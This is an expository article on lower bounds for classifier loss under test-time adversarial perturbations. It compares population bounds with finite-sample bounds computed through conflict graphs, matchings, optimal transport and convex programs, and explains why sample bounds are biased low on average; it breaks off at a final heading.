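# Population-level and finite-sample lower bounds on adversarial loss, and why the gap between them grows with dimension

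## What is the lowest possible adversarial loss, for a population and for a sample?

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, for instance the digit 3 or 7 to a scan of handwriting. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. In images the change can be nearly invisible. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) also lists attacks on traffic-sign recognition, speaker recognition and software that judges the sentiment of a text. Better training would remove some of the resulting error, but no classifier can avoid the rest. If an attacker can turn a 3 and a 7 into the same picture, no classifier can label that picture correctly in both cases.

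A lower bound on adversarial loss measures the error under attack that no classifier can avoid. It depends only on the data and the attacker. The bound has one value for the population, meaning the probability distribution from which all inputs come, and another for a finite sample of inputs. Researchers usually compute the sample value, although they want to know the population value.

### The attacker and the robust loss

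In this threat model, the attacker does not interfere with training and acts only at test time. Given an input x with true label y, the attacker replaces x with some x′ at most a distance ε away, where ε is called the budget. Distance is measured in a stated norm, usually the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) or the largest change to any single coordinate (ℓ∞). The attacker knows both the classifier and the true label, and picks the x′ that maximizes the classifier's loss. The classifier receives only x′. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, define the attacker a little more generally, through a set of permitted replacements for each input, which is usually the ball of radius ε around x.

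The robust loss of a classifier h is its expected loss against this attacker:

R(h, ε) = E[ max of loss(h(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

The expectation runs over random labelled inputs (x, y). With the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R(h, ε) is the probability that a random input lies within ε of some point where h gives the wrong label.

"Wrong" here means different from the label of the original input. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, note that under this definition even the best possible classifier for clean data can have a positive robust loss. A loss of zero requires the two classes to lie at least 2ε apart, since the attacker can move a point of either class by ε towards the other. Some authors instead compare the answer with the correct label at x′. If every point has one correct label, the perfect classifier then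 has zero loss at every budget, so there is no positive lower bound.

Neural networks are trained on smoother losses because the 0-1 loss is not differentiable. The most common is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The robust version takes the worst x′, as before. A classifier that always gives each of two classes probability 1/2 has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, on every input, whatever the attacker does. So for two equally frequent classes, the lowest robust cross-entropy never exceeds ln 2, just as the lowest robust error rate never exceeds 1/2.

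Trained networks can do far worse than this trivial answer. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) trained one network architecture on handwritten digits at a Euclidean budget of 3.0, varying only the nonlinear function inside its units. Two of the variants had final robust training losses of 1.06 and 13.0.

### The lowest loss over all classifiers

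The population bound is the lowest robust loss that any classifier can reach on the true distribution:

L*(ε) = infimum of R(h, ε) over all measurable classifiers h

"Measurable" excludes functions so irregular that their expected loss is undefined. This condition needs more care when there is an attacker. Pydi and Jog showed in 2022 that the set of inputs an attacker can push into a measurable region need not be measurable itself. Dai, Ding and colleagues note in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (2023) that this problem does not arise for distributions on finitely many points.

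Every ordinary neural network is a measurable function, so the networks with a given architecture form a subset of all classifiers. The minimum loss over a subset cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole set, so L*(ε) is a lower bound for every network, whatever its architecture or training. No network is guaranteed to reach this bound, because the best classifier may be one that no network of practical size can represent or that no training method can find.

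Suppose inputs are one-dimensional, with class A uniform between 0 and 1, class B uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, and both classes equally frequent. Half of all inputs fall between 0.5 and 1, where both classes are equally likely, so any classifier gets half of those wrong. The lowest possible error rate with no attacker, called the Bayes error, is therefore 0.25.

An attacker with a budget ε of at most 0.25 can shift every A input right by ε and every B input left by ε. This widens the overlap from 0.5 to 0.5 + 2ε and raises the best possible error rate to 0.25 + ε, so no classifier can have a lower robust loss. A classifier that labels inputs below 0.75 as A and those above as B achieves this bound. It fails on A inputs above 0.75 − ε and B inputs below 0.75 + ε, which make up a share of 0.25 + ε of each class. So L*(ε) = 0.25 + ε, which reaches 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, at ε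 = 0.25.

More than one classifier can attain the minimum adversarial loss. In this example, every threshold from 0.4 to 1.1 does so at ε = 0.1. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls any such classifier an "adversarial Bayes classifier".

The bound in the example is the sum of 0.25, the loss without an attack, and ε, the loss the attack adds. Zhang and colleagues extend this split to classifiers in general, writing robust loss as the Bayes error L*(0), plus the unavoidable increase due to the attack, L*(ε) − L*(0), plus the classifier's distance from the optimum, R(h, ε) − L*(ε).

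The lowest possible loss under attack is never below the Bayes error. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a short proof: for any fixed classifier an attacker can only raise the loss, and without an attacker no classifier beats the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes the stronger claim that the irreducible error under attack is greater than the Bayes error. This is not always true, since both are zero when the classes lie more than 2ε apart.

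### The same minimum on a finite sample

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs. Researchers have a sample instead, say n inputs from each class and 2n in all. They treat it as if it were the whole distribution, with probability 1/(2n) on each point, and minimise again:

L_n(ε) = minimum over all measurable h of (1/2n) Σᵢ [ max of loss(h(x′), yᵢ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε ]

The sample bound is the lowest possible adversarial loss on a given sample. A computer can find it because it depends only on which sampled points of different classes the attacker can move to the same place. Researchers record this information in a conflict graph.

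The gap is L*(ε) − L_n(ε). The population bound is fixed, but the sample bound changes with the draw, and an unusual sample can make the gap negative, so the relevant quantity is the average gap over samples. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study the same pair of quantities for attackers who face a penalty that rises smoothly with distance instead of a hard limit. They prove that, under certain conditions, the sample value's fluctuations around its own average become normally distributed as the sample grows. They add that this average may differ from the population value, which leaves a potential bias.

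The gap is simplest when there is no attacker. Suppose the data are continuous, so that no single point has positive probability. Then the 2n sampled points are all different with probability one, and a classifier that memorizes their labels makes no error on the sample, so L_n(0) = 0. L*(0) is the Bayes error, which is 0.25 in the interval example and close to 0.5 when the two classes have nearly the same distribution. The gap therefore equals the Bayes error for every n.

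A classifier that achieves this zero loss can be useless. For example, one that answers A on the stored A points and B everywhere else has zero loss on the sample, but its error rate on the population is 1/2 because it gets every new A input wrong.

Few people would mistake this zero for an estimate of the Bayes error. The mistake is easier to make at a positive budget, because L_n(ε) rises above zero once two sampled points of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, and a positive value looks informative.

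A sample resembles its distribution more and more closely as it grows, but this alone does not guarantee that the two bounds will eventually agree. Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally likely points in the plane, each of a different class, and a hard budget of 1. The attacker can bring all three to one spot, so the lowest error rate is 2/3. If one of the points is moved outward even slightly, the attacker can no longer bring it together with the others, and the lowest error rate drops to 1/3.

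### Two other gaps that look similar

The gap between the bounds involves no trained model. Papers on robust training often report two other differences, which do.

The train–test gap is the difference between a model's robust loss on new data and on its training data. It results from overfitting, which is why *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) warns against assessing a predictor by its training loss alone. The fitting gap is the difference between a model's robust loss on a dataset and the sample bound for that dataset. It shows how far training fell short of the best possible fit, whether because the network was too small or the optimisation went badly.

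The 2021 experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues include an example of each without the other. The figures are robust cross-entropy for networks trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training), with attack budgets measured in Euclidean distance.

| Data and budget | Sample bound | Training loss | Test loss | Fitting gap | Train–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), ε = 5.0 | 0.401 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.050 | 0 |
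| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), ε = 1.0 | 0 | 0 | about 1 | 0 | about 1 |

The model performed equally well on training and test data for the clothing pictures, but it did not reach the optimum. It fitted the training photographs perfectly but failed on new ones. Neither row includes the population bound, because nobody knows it for these data.

The three gaps fit together in one equation:

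R(h, ε) − L*(ε) = train–test gap + fitting gap − [L*(ε) − L_n(ε)]

The left side measures how far a defence is from the best possible loss on new data. Comparing a model's test loss directly with the sample bound leaves out the last term, and so overstates the room for improvement by exactly the gap. For the photographs, that comparison gives a shortfall of about 1, part of which may be unavoidable. But the population bound cannot exceed 0.693, so at least 0.3 of the loss was avoidable, and always answering one half would have done better than the trained network.

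### Why researchers compute such bounds

Bhagoji and colleagues noted in 2019 that stronger attacks had made most proposed defences against adversarial attacks ineffective. A lower bound on adversarial loss over all classifiers does not depend on any particular attack or defence, and Dai and colleagues hope that such a bound will let practitioners measure progress without waiting for the next attack.

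The 2019 paper proposes using the bound to judge a defence, by comparing the defence's robust loss with it, and to decide whether a budget is big or small. If L*(ε) is near 1/2, no classifier can do much better than guessing, so a high loss is not due to a flaw in the defence. If L*(ε) is near zero, a good classifier exists, but the methods have not yet found it.

Both uses require the population bound. Replacing it with a sample bound that is too low makes defences seem further from the optimum, and budgets more manageable, than they are.

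In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the population and sample bounds on synthetic Gaussian data, for which the population bound has an exact formula. They found that the gap between the bounds grows with the dimension of the data, and concluded that sample bounds need careful handling when the underlying distribution is unknown, especially when there are few samples.

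## How is the lower bound computed from a finite dataset?

With two classes, a computer can find the sample bound L_n(ε) exactly from the distances between sampled points of different classes.

### From distances to a conflict graph

Suppose a dataset has n points from class A and n from class B. The attacker can move two of them to the same place exactly when the balls of radius ε around them overlap, which in any norm means the points are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint is then within ε of both. If they are farther apart, the triangle inequality rules out a common point. The midpoint of two images is their pixel-by-pixel average, which is also a valid image.

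The conflict graph has one vertex for each of the 2n points and an edge between an A point and a B point whenever their distance is at most 2ε. Points of the same class never share an edge, because confusing them causes no classification error. The graph is therefore bipartite, meaning that its vertices form two groups and edges run only between the groups.

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues built the graph by computing the n × n table of distances between images in the two classes and adding an edge wherever the distance was at most 2ε. With their 2,000 images per class, the table has four million entries. The same table can be used for every budget ε because only the threshold changes. Increasing ε can only add edges, so L_n(ε) never decreases.

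*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) joins points that are at most ε apart, instead of 2ε. The resulting lower bound is still valid for an attacker with budget ε, but it is weaker, equal to the bound that the 2ε rule gives for a budget of ε/2.

### From a matching to the bound

Each edge forces an error on at least one of its two endpoints, because the attacker can move both to the same x′, which gets only one label.

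Counting edges would overstate the damage, though. If one A point conflicts with a hundred B points, a classifier can get the A point wrong and all hundred B points right. To be sure that the errors are separate, one has to count edges that share no vertex, which is to say a matching. A matching with M edges involves 2M different points, and every classifier gets at least M of them wrong. The largest matching gives the strongest result:

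L_n(ε) = M / (2n), where M is the number of edges in a maximum matching

The attack behind this formula does not depend on the classifier. The attacker moves both points of each matched pair to their midpoint and leaves all other points alone.

The argument so far shows only that the loss cannot be lower than M/(2n). König's theorem implies that some classifier reaches this value. By this theorem, the number of edges in a maximum matching of a bipartite graph equals the smallest number of vertices that together touch every edge. Removing such a set of M vertices leaves 2n − M points with no edges between them. A classifier that answers A within ε of any remaining A point, and B everywhere else, labels the remaining A points correctly wherever the attacker moves them. It also labels the remaining B points correctly, because their balls do not overlap with those of the remaining A points. Only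 the M removed points can be misclassified, so the loss is at most M/(2n).

The sample bound therefore rises in steps of 1/(2n), from 0 when the graph has no edges to 1/2 when the matching covers every point.

The rest of this section uses an example with six points on a line and ε = 1. Point a1 is at 0, b1 at −1.5 and b2 at 1.5, while a2, a3 and b3 are at 10, 20 and 30. The only edges are a1–b1 and a1–b2. Both edges share a1, so M = 1 and the lowest possible error rate is 1/6. The best classifier gets only a1 wrong.

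In larger graphs, a program that adds edges until no more fit can stop at half the size of a maximum matching. Suppose one A point conflicts with two B points, and a second A point conflicts only with the first of these. If the program starts by pairing the first A point with the first B point, it can add nothing more, although a matching of two edges exists. Exact algorithms avoid this by replacing edges they have already chosen. Dohmatob adapts one from Harel and Mannor's 2015 work on comparing two samples, with a running time proportional to k·n^1.5, where k is the average number of edges per point. A matching smaller than the maximum still gives a valid but weaker lower bound.

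### The same result as a transport problem

Bhagoji and colleagues arrived at the matching through optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. A transport plan pairs the probability mass of class A with the mass of class B, and each pairing has a cost. In their version the cost is 0 if the attacker can make the two points indistinguishable and 1 otherwise. How far apart the points are makes no difference beyond that. If C(ε) is the lowest total cost, with each class having a total mass of 1, their theorem for two equally frequent classes is

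C(ε) = 1 − 2L*(ε)

The sample version follows by counting. A plan pairs every A point with a B point. At most M pairs add nothing to the total, and each of the other n − M adds 1/n, so the smallest possible total is 1 − M/n, or 1 − 2L_n(ε). In the six-point example it is 2/3. The 2019 paper computes the bound in this form, using a standard routine in SciPy, a Python library, to find the pairing with the smallest total from a table of zeros and ones.

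The theorem also holds for continuous distributions, which have no finite graph. In the earlier example of two overlapping intervals, A from 0 to 1 and B from 0.5 to 1.5, a budget of 0.1 means that pairing points up to 0.2 apart has a cost of 0. Shifting A right by 0.2 makes it overlap with 70% of B, so the remaining 30% of the mass has a cost of 1. This gives L*(0.1) = (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35, the same value as before. With no attacker, only pairings of identical points have a cost of 0. The total cost is then the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and the theorem reduces to the textbook formula for the Bayes error.

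The proof uses duality. Any transport plan gives a lower bound on the loss, because it describes conflicts that the attacker can exploit, while any classifier gives an upper bound. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best plan and the best classifier give the same value, under mild conditions that attacks within a norm ball satisfy. They note that on finite spaces their theorem is essentially König's theorem. They also used the transport form to derive an exact formula for Gaussian data, by finding a plan and a classifier with matching values.

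One-to-one pairing doesn't work when classes have different sizes or points have different weights, as they may in real samples. A linear program, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, can instead split a point's weight among several partners. Dohmatob gives this version for two weighted samples.

### The bound for cross-entropy

Cross-entropy depends on the probability that a classifier assigns to the true class, so a matching alone does not determine the minimum cross-entropy. In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues showed how to compute this minimum from the same graph.

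For each sampled point v, let q_v be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to v's true class anywhere within the attacker's reach. The robust cross-entropy at v is then −ln q_v. If an edge joins u and v, the attacker can move both to some x′, where the probabilities of the two classes add up to 1. Since q_u and q_v are each at most the probability of their own point's class at x′, q_u + q_v ≤ 1.

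There is one such constraint per edge, and no others are needed except that each q lies between 0 and 1. Given any numbers that satisfy them, one can construct a classifier to match. At each location x′, set the probability of A to the largest q among the A points within ε, or to 0 if there are none, and give the rest to B. Every point then receives at least its q. The search over all classifiers becomes a search over 2n numbers:

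minimize −(1/2n) Σ ln q_v, subject to 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1 for every point and q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every edge

This is a convex program, so any local minimum is also global. Its optimal value is known in information theory as graph entropy, which János Körner introduced in 1973 for a coding problem.

Maximizing the average q under the same constraints, instead of minimizing cross-entropy, gives the highest possible accuracy under attack, and therefore the lowest possible error rate. With two classes, some optimal solution uses only the values 0 and 1, so a classifier can't lower its error rate by answering at random. Under cross-entropy, a q of 0 gives an infinite loss, so the classifier has to hedge between classes to keep every q above 0.

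In the six-point example, a2, a3 and b3 have no conflicts and get q = 1. If a1 gets t, then b1 and b2 can each get 1 − t. The loss from these three points, −ln t − 2 ln(1 − t), is lowest at t = 1/3.

| Point | Conflicts with | q for lowest error rate | q for lowest cross-entropy | −ln q in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1, b2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.099 |
| b1 | a1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.405 |
| b2 | a1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.405 |
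| a2, a3, b3 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The losses add up to 1.910, and dividing by six gives a cross-entropy bound of about 0.318. Answering 1/2 at all three conflicting points would give 0.347.

The attacker's best strategy is to always move b1 to −0.75 and b2 to 0.75, and to move a1 to either place with equal probability. An input at 0.75 then comes from b2 twice as often as from a1, so the correct probability for class A there is 1/3.

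In general, the cross-entropy bound is at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, times the error-rate bound, because q_u + q_v ≤ 1 implies that −ln q_u − ln q_v is at least 2 ln 2 for each pair in a matching. It can be higher, as in the example, where this rule gives only 0.231. Both bounds are zero at exactly the budgets where the conflict graph has no edges.

### Solving the program with OptProb

Standard software can solve the convex program but becomes slow when the graph has many edges. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote a faster algorithm, OptProb, which uses the fact that the graph is bipartite.

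OptProb starts by setting each point's q to its class's share of the points. To test these values, it weights the points so that the two classes have equal total weight, then finds the heaviest set of points with no edges among them. If no such set is heavier than either class alone, the starting values are optimal. Otherwise, points in the heaviest set should have a higher q than their starting value, and the other points a lower or equal one. OptProb then puts the A points in the set and the B points outside it in one group, and the remaining points in another, and repeats the procedure in each group.

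In the six-point example, every q starts at 1/2. The heaviest conflict-free set contains every point except a1. The high A points, a2 and a3, form a group with no B points and get q = 1. The other group is a1, b1, b2 and b3, with class shares of 1/4 and 3/4. Its heaviest conflict-free set is a1 and b3, so b3 splits off and gets q = 1, leaving a1, b1 and b2. The shares are now 1/3 and 2/3, and the algorithm stops because no conflict-free set is heavier than either class.

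In the worst case, each round of OptProb separates only one point, so a graph with 2n points can need about 2n rounds. In practice, it is much faster than this worst case. On CIFAR-10, OptProb ran up to 3,000 times faster than CVXOPT, a general convex solver, which exceeded the 10,000-second time limit at every budget above 5.6.

The same solution also gives the error-rate bound. Points with q above 1/2 count as correct and those below 1/2 as errors. Two conflicting points with q = 1/2 cannot both be correct, so Bhagoji and colleagues assign all tied points to the same class. In the example, only a1 falls below 1/2, which again gives one error in six.

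### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a list of conflicting pairs no longer determines the bound. For example, suppose three equally likely points, each from a different class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The attacker can move any two of them to the same place if the sides are at most 2ε long. The attacker can move all three to the same place only if the triangle's centre is within ε of every corner, which requires sides of at most √3·ε, or about 1.73ε.

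Dai and colleagues record such cases in a conflict hypergraph. A hyperedge is a set of points, all from different classes, that the attacker can move to the same place. The probabilities at that place add up to 1, so the q values in each hyperedge add up to at most 1. Maximizing the average q under these constraints is a linear program, and one minus the maximum is the sample bound.

For a triangle with sides of 1.8ε, the points conflict only in pairs, so each point can have q = 1/2 and the lowest loss is 1/2. With sides of 1.7ε, all three points form a hyperedge, so their q values add up to at most 1 and the lowest loss rises to 2/3.

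Achieving a loss of 1/2 requires a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes. A classifier with fixed answers gets at most one of the three points right, so its loss is at least 2/3 in both triangles. This difference arises only when there are more than two classes. In that case, computing the best loss for fixed answers requires finding the largest set of points without conflicts, an NP-hard problem for which no efficient general method is known. The linear program avoids this difficulty, and its value is a lower bound for both kinds of classifier.

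For Euclidean attacks, Dai and colleagues test whether a set of points forms a hyperedge by computing the radius of the smallest sphere that contains them and comparing it with ε. This requires only the distances between the points, not their coordinates in d dimensions. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the balls are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and the test is simpler because the boxes all share a point whenever every two of them overlap.

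*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) formulates this problem as multimarginal transport, which couples more than two distributions. The attacker stacks equal amounts of mass from different classes in one place, and each stack counts only once toward the total mass. A classifier can be right about only one class in a stack, so the lowest total the attacker can reach equals the best accuracy under attack. In the six-point example, stacking a1 on b1 reduces the total from 1 to 5/6, so the loss is 1/6.

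The paper offers two ways to compute this total. The first, a linear program with one variable for each possible stack, is exact but can become very slow at large budgets. The second adapts the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds an entropy term of strength η to the transport cost. The best plan then has a simple form, and the algorithm finds it by rescaling the mass of one class at a time until the totals match the sample. This method is much faster at large budgets but approximate. In experiments by García Trillos and colleagues, the Sinkhorn values were always lower than the linear program's. Reducing η narrows the difference, but the computation tends to become unstable below about η = 0.01.

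### Leaving out large hyperedges

The main obstacle in the multi-class case is the number of sets to check. Ten classes with 100 points each give about 10^20 possible hyperedges. García Trillos and colleagues build larger sets only from smaller ones that already form hyperedges, since the attacker cannot bring four points together if any three of them cannot be brought together. At small budgets, this eliminates most candidates.

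Both groups also truncate the hypergraph by ignoring all hyperedges larger than a chosen size m. With m = 3, the number of sets in the example falls to at most about 120 million. Truncation removes constraints from the linear program, so the highest accuracy can only rise and the computed loss can only fall. The result is still a valid lower bound on the loss for the sample, but it may be lower than L_n(ε).

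Dai and colleagues show that the truncated value is the exact value of a game that is easier for the classifier. In this game, the attacker must supply both x′ and a list of m classes that includes the true one. In the triangle with sides of 1.7ε, a list of two classes rules out the third, and the loss falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

García Trillos and colleagues prove a limit on this error. A stack of k classes, with k greater than m, contributes at most (k/m − 1) times its mass, where the mass is counted once rather than once per class. In the triangle, the best attack puts all three classes in one stack with a mass of 1/3. For m = 2 the limit is (3/2 − 1) × 1/3 = 1/6, which is the difference between 2/3 and 1/2. The error is therefore small whenever the best attack puts little mass in large stacks, even if many large hyperedges exist. Both groups found this was the case for images at small budgets.

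Another method needs even less computation. It computes the two-class bound for every pair of classes and combines the results. Dai and colleagues found that the resulting bound is much looser than the one from truncation, because it corresponds to a weaker attacker, who has to choose which other class to imitate before seeing the input.

Dai and colleagues check the truncation error by computing an upper limit on L_n(ε). They use a generalization of the Caro–Wei theorem, which guarantees that any graph contains a conflict-free set of at least a certain size. A classifier can get every point in such a set right, which limits how large L_n(ε) can be. If this limit is close to the truncated value, including larger hyperedges would change the result little. More computing time can reduce the truncation error but not the gap between L_n(ε) and L*(ε), which remains even when the sample problem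 is solved exactly.

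## Why is the sample bound too low on average?

The best classifier for a sample can fit chance patterns in that sample, such as a region where only one class appeared. These patterns do not recur in new data. The lowest loss on a sample is therefore, on average, no higher than the lowest loss on the population, and usually lower.

### An example with two cells

Suppose the population occupies K cells, each with one spot for class A and one for class B. The two spots in a cell are at most 2ε apart, and spots in different cells are more than 2ε apart. A point of either class is equally likely to fall in any cell.

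With no attacker, a classifier can separate the spots without error. An attacker with budget ε can move both spots in a cell to their midpoint, where an input's position gives no information about its class. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so L*(ε) = 1/2.

Now suppose K = 2 and we draw one point from each class, which gives four equally likely samples. The table gives the robust loss on each sample for the four classifiers that use one label per cell. Using two labels within a cell would only help the attacker.

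| Cell of the A point | Cell of the B point | A in both cells | A in cell 1, B in cell 2 | B in cell 1, A in cell 2 | B in both cells | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each classifier's sample loss averages 1/2, which is also its population loss. The lowest sample loss averages only 1/4, because some classifier fits the sample perfectly whenever the two points fall in different cells. That classifier varies with the sample and does no better than guessing on new data.

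### The general proof

For a fixed classifier h, let R_n(h, ε) be its robust loss on the sample, meaning the average over the 2n points. Each sampled point is a random draw from its class. If the classes are equally frequent in the population, the average over samples is therefore the population loss:

E[R_n(h, ε)] = R(h, ε)

The sample bound is the minimum of R_n(h, ε) over all classifiers, so it cannot exceed R_n(h, ε) for any particular h. Averaging over samples gives E[L_n(ε)] ≤ R(h, ε). Since this holds for every h, it also holds for the lowest value that the right side can take:

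E[L_n(ε)] ≤ L*(ε)

The two sides are equal if a single classifier is optimal for the population and for practically every sample. This happens when the classes lie more than 2ε apart, which makes both bounds zero, and when the attacker can confuse every A point with every B point, which makes both 1/2. Between these extremes, the best classifier usually varies from sample to sample, so the average sample bound is too low.

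The proof holds for any number of classes, any dimension and any kind of attack. It only requires the loss to be non-negative, so it also works for cross-entropy. In the two-cell example, the lowest cross-entropy is ln 2 when the points share a cell and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.347, half the population value of 0.693. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, study the same minimum over all measurable classifiers for a broad family of convex losses, including the quadratic loss. These bounds are also too low on average when computed from a sample, for the same reason.

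### The same inequality in stochastic programming

Operations researchers proved this inequality for stochastic programming long before anyone applied it to adversarial attacks. Stochastic programming deals with decisions whose cost depends on something random, such as future demand. The ideal decision minimizes the expected cost, which is often impossible to compute. A common substitute is to minimize the average cost over a random sample of cases, which is called sample average approximation. For adversarial loss, the decision is the classifier, the cases are labelled inputs, and the cost is the loss after the attack.

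In *A Branch and Bound Method for Stochastic Global Optimization* (working paper 1996, journal article 1998), Norkin, Pflug and Ruszczynski use the example of placing facilities to serve customers whose locations are random. With one facility and a sample of one customer, the best location is where that customer is, and the cost is zero. No location has zero cost for all customers. The paper uses such optimistic values as lower bounds, which help an algorithm discard regions that cannot contain the best decision.

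Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, attribute the optimism to "inside information". The sample optimum is chosen using only the cases in the sample, while the true optimum has to account for everything that could happen. Their theorem requires the sample average to be an unbiased estimate of the expected cost for every decision, but the cost need not be convex or smooth, and the cases need not be independent. Drawing exactly n points from each of two equally frequent classes gives such an unbiased estimate.

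Mak and colleagues use a value that errs on the low side to judge how much a proposed decision could still be improved. They solve the sample problem for several independent batches and average the results, which gives a lower confidence limit on the best possible cost. This average can't provide the upper limit, so they get it by measuring the cost of the proposed decision on separate random cases.

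### More samples never lower the average

The average sample bound never falls as n grows. The proof starts with a sample of n + 1 points from each class, arranged in n + 1 pairs of one A point and one B point. Leaving out one pair at a time gives n + 1 smaller samples. Each pair appears in exactly n of these, so for any fixed classifier, the loss on the full sample is the average of its losses on the smaller samples.

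The bound for the full sample uses one classifier for all the smaller samples, while the bound for each smaller sample uses the classifier that suits it best. Therefore:

L_{n+1}(ε) ≥ average of the n + 1 bounds for the smaller samples

Each smaller sample is a random sample with n points per class, so averaging over all draws gives E[L_{n+1}(ε)] ≥ E[L_n(ε)]. Mak et al. and Norkin et al. arrived at this argument independently.

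More generally, the lowest loss is concave in the distribution, because each classifier's loss in the formula that Dai and colleagues use is linear in the probabilities of the data points, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. The lowest loss on a mixture of distributions is therefore at least the average of the lowest losses on its components. The full sample is an equal mixture of the smaller samples, which gives the result above. The population distribution is the average of all possible sample distributions, so E[L_n(ε)] ≤ L*(ε).

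An individual sample bound can fall as the sample grows. Two conflicting points have a bound of 1/2, but adding one isolated point from each class reduces it to 1/4.

In the cell example with K = 2, the average bound rises from 0.25 at n = 1 to 0.3125 at n = 2. The largest matching in a cell with a points of class A and b points of class B has min(a, b) edges, so M is the sum of these minimums over all cells. For n = 2, M equals 2 − |a − b|, where a and b are the counts in the first cell. The difference |a − b| is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8, so it averages 3/4, and the average bound is (2 − 3/4)/4 = 0.3125.

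When there are far more cells than points, few cells contain more than one point. Each of the n² possible A–B pairs shares a cell with probability 1/K, so a sample has about n²/K conflicts, and almost none of them share a point. Dividing by 2n gives an average bound of about n/(2K). For K = 1,000, the values are:

| Points per class (n) | Average sample bound | Population bound | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
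| 10 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.455 |
| 1,000 | 0.238 | 0.5 | 0.262 |
| 10,000 | 0.411 | 0.5 | 0.089 |
| 100,000 | 0.472 | 0.5 | 0.028 |

Even with as many points per class as there are cells, the average is less than half the population bound.

In 2021 experiments on image data, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the bound rose as they used more samples, while the proportion of A–B pairs in conflict hardly changed. That proportion estimates the collision probability p(ε), the probability that a random A point and a random B point are in conflict. The estimate is unbiased because it involves no minimization. But each point has about n·p(ε) possible partners, and this number grows with the sample size n, so a larger share of the points can be matched.

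The average never falls as n grows, but it may not reach the population bound. Norkin and colleagues prove convergence when the possible decisions form a closed, bounded set in a finite-dimensional space and the cost varies continuously with the decision. The set of all classifiers does not fit this description. As noted earlier, the sample bound is zero for every n when the data are continuous and there is no attacker.

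Even when the bias eventually vanishes, it often shrinks slowly and can still be significant for large samples, as Dentcheva and Lin (2021) found in numerical experiments in *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization*. For adversarial loss, the rate depends on the distribution and can be extremely slow in high dimension.

### How far can a single sample overshoot?

The sample bound can be higher than the population bound for a particular sample, even though it is lower on average. In the earlier example of two overlapping intervals, L*(0.1) is 0.35. With one point per class, the sample bound is 1/2 if the points are within 0.2 of each other and 0 otherwise. The points are that close with probability 0.2, so the average sample bound is only 0.1.

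For the 0-1 loss, large samples rarely overshoot by much. Replacing one of the 2n examples changes any classifier's loss on the sample by at most 1/(2n), so the minimum also changes by at most 1/(2n). McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, applies to any function of independent random variables that changes little when one of them changes. Here it gives, for any t > 0:

P(L_n(ε) ≥ E[L_n(ε)] + t) ≤ exp(−4nt²)

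Since E[L_n(ε)] is at most L*(ε), it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L*(ε) ≥ L_n(ε) − √(ln(1/δ) / (4n))

For n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 0.012. A sample bound of 0.2 then implies, with 95% confidence, that every classifier has a robust loss of at least 0.188 on the population. The correction does not depend on the dimension, but it is larger for small samples, about 0.087 at n = 100.

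The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from the population and that the researcher chose the budget before seeing the results. Dividing δ by 100 extends the guarantee to a curve of 100 budgets at once, but raises the correction at n = 5,000 to about 0.019. With more than two classes, the guarantee also holds for the value computed from a truncated hypergraph, because that value never exceeds the sample bound.

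This argument does not carry over directly to cross-entropy, because the loss on a single example has no upper limit. However, a lower bound on the error rate implies a lower bound on cross-entropy that is at least 2 ln 2 times as large. This holds for a sample and also for the population, where a transport plan from Bhagoji and colleagues' 2019 theorem replaces the matching. An error rate of at least 0.188 therefore implies a cross-entropy of at least 0.26.

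### Why a narrow spread is not reassuring

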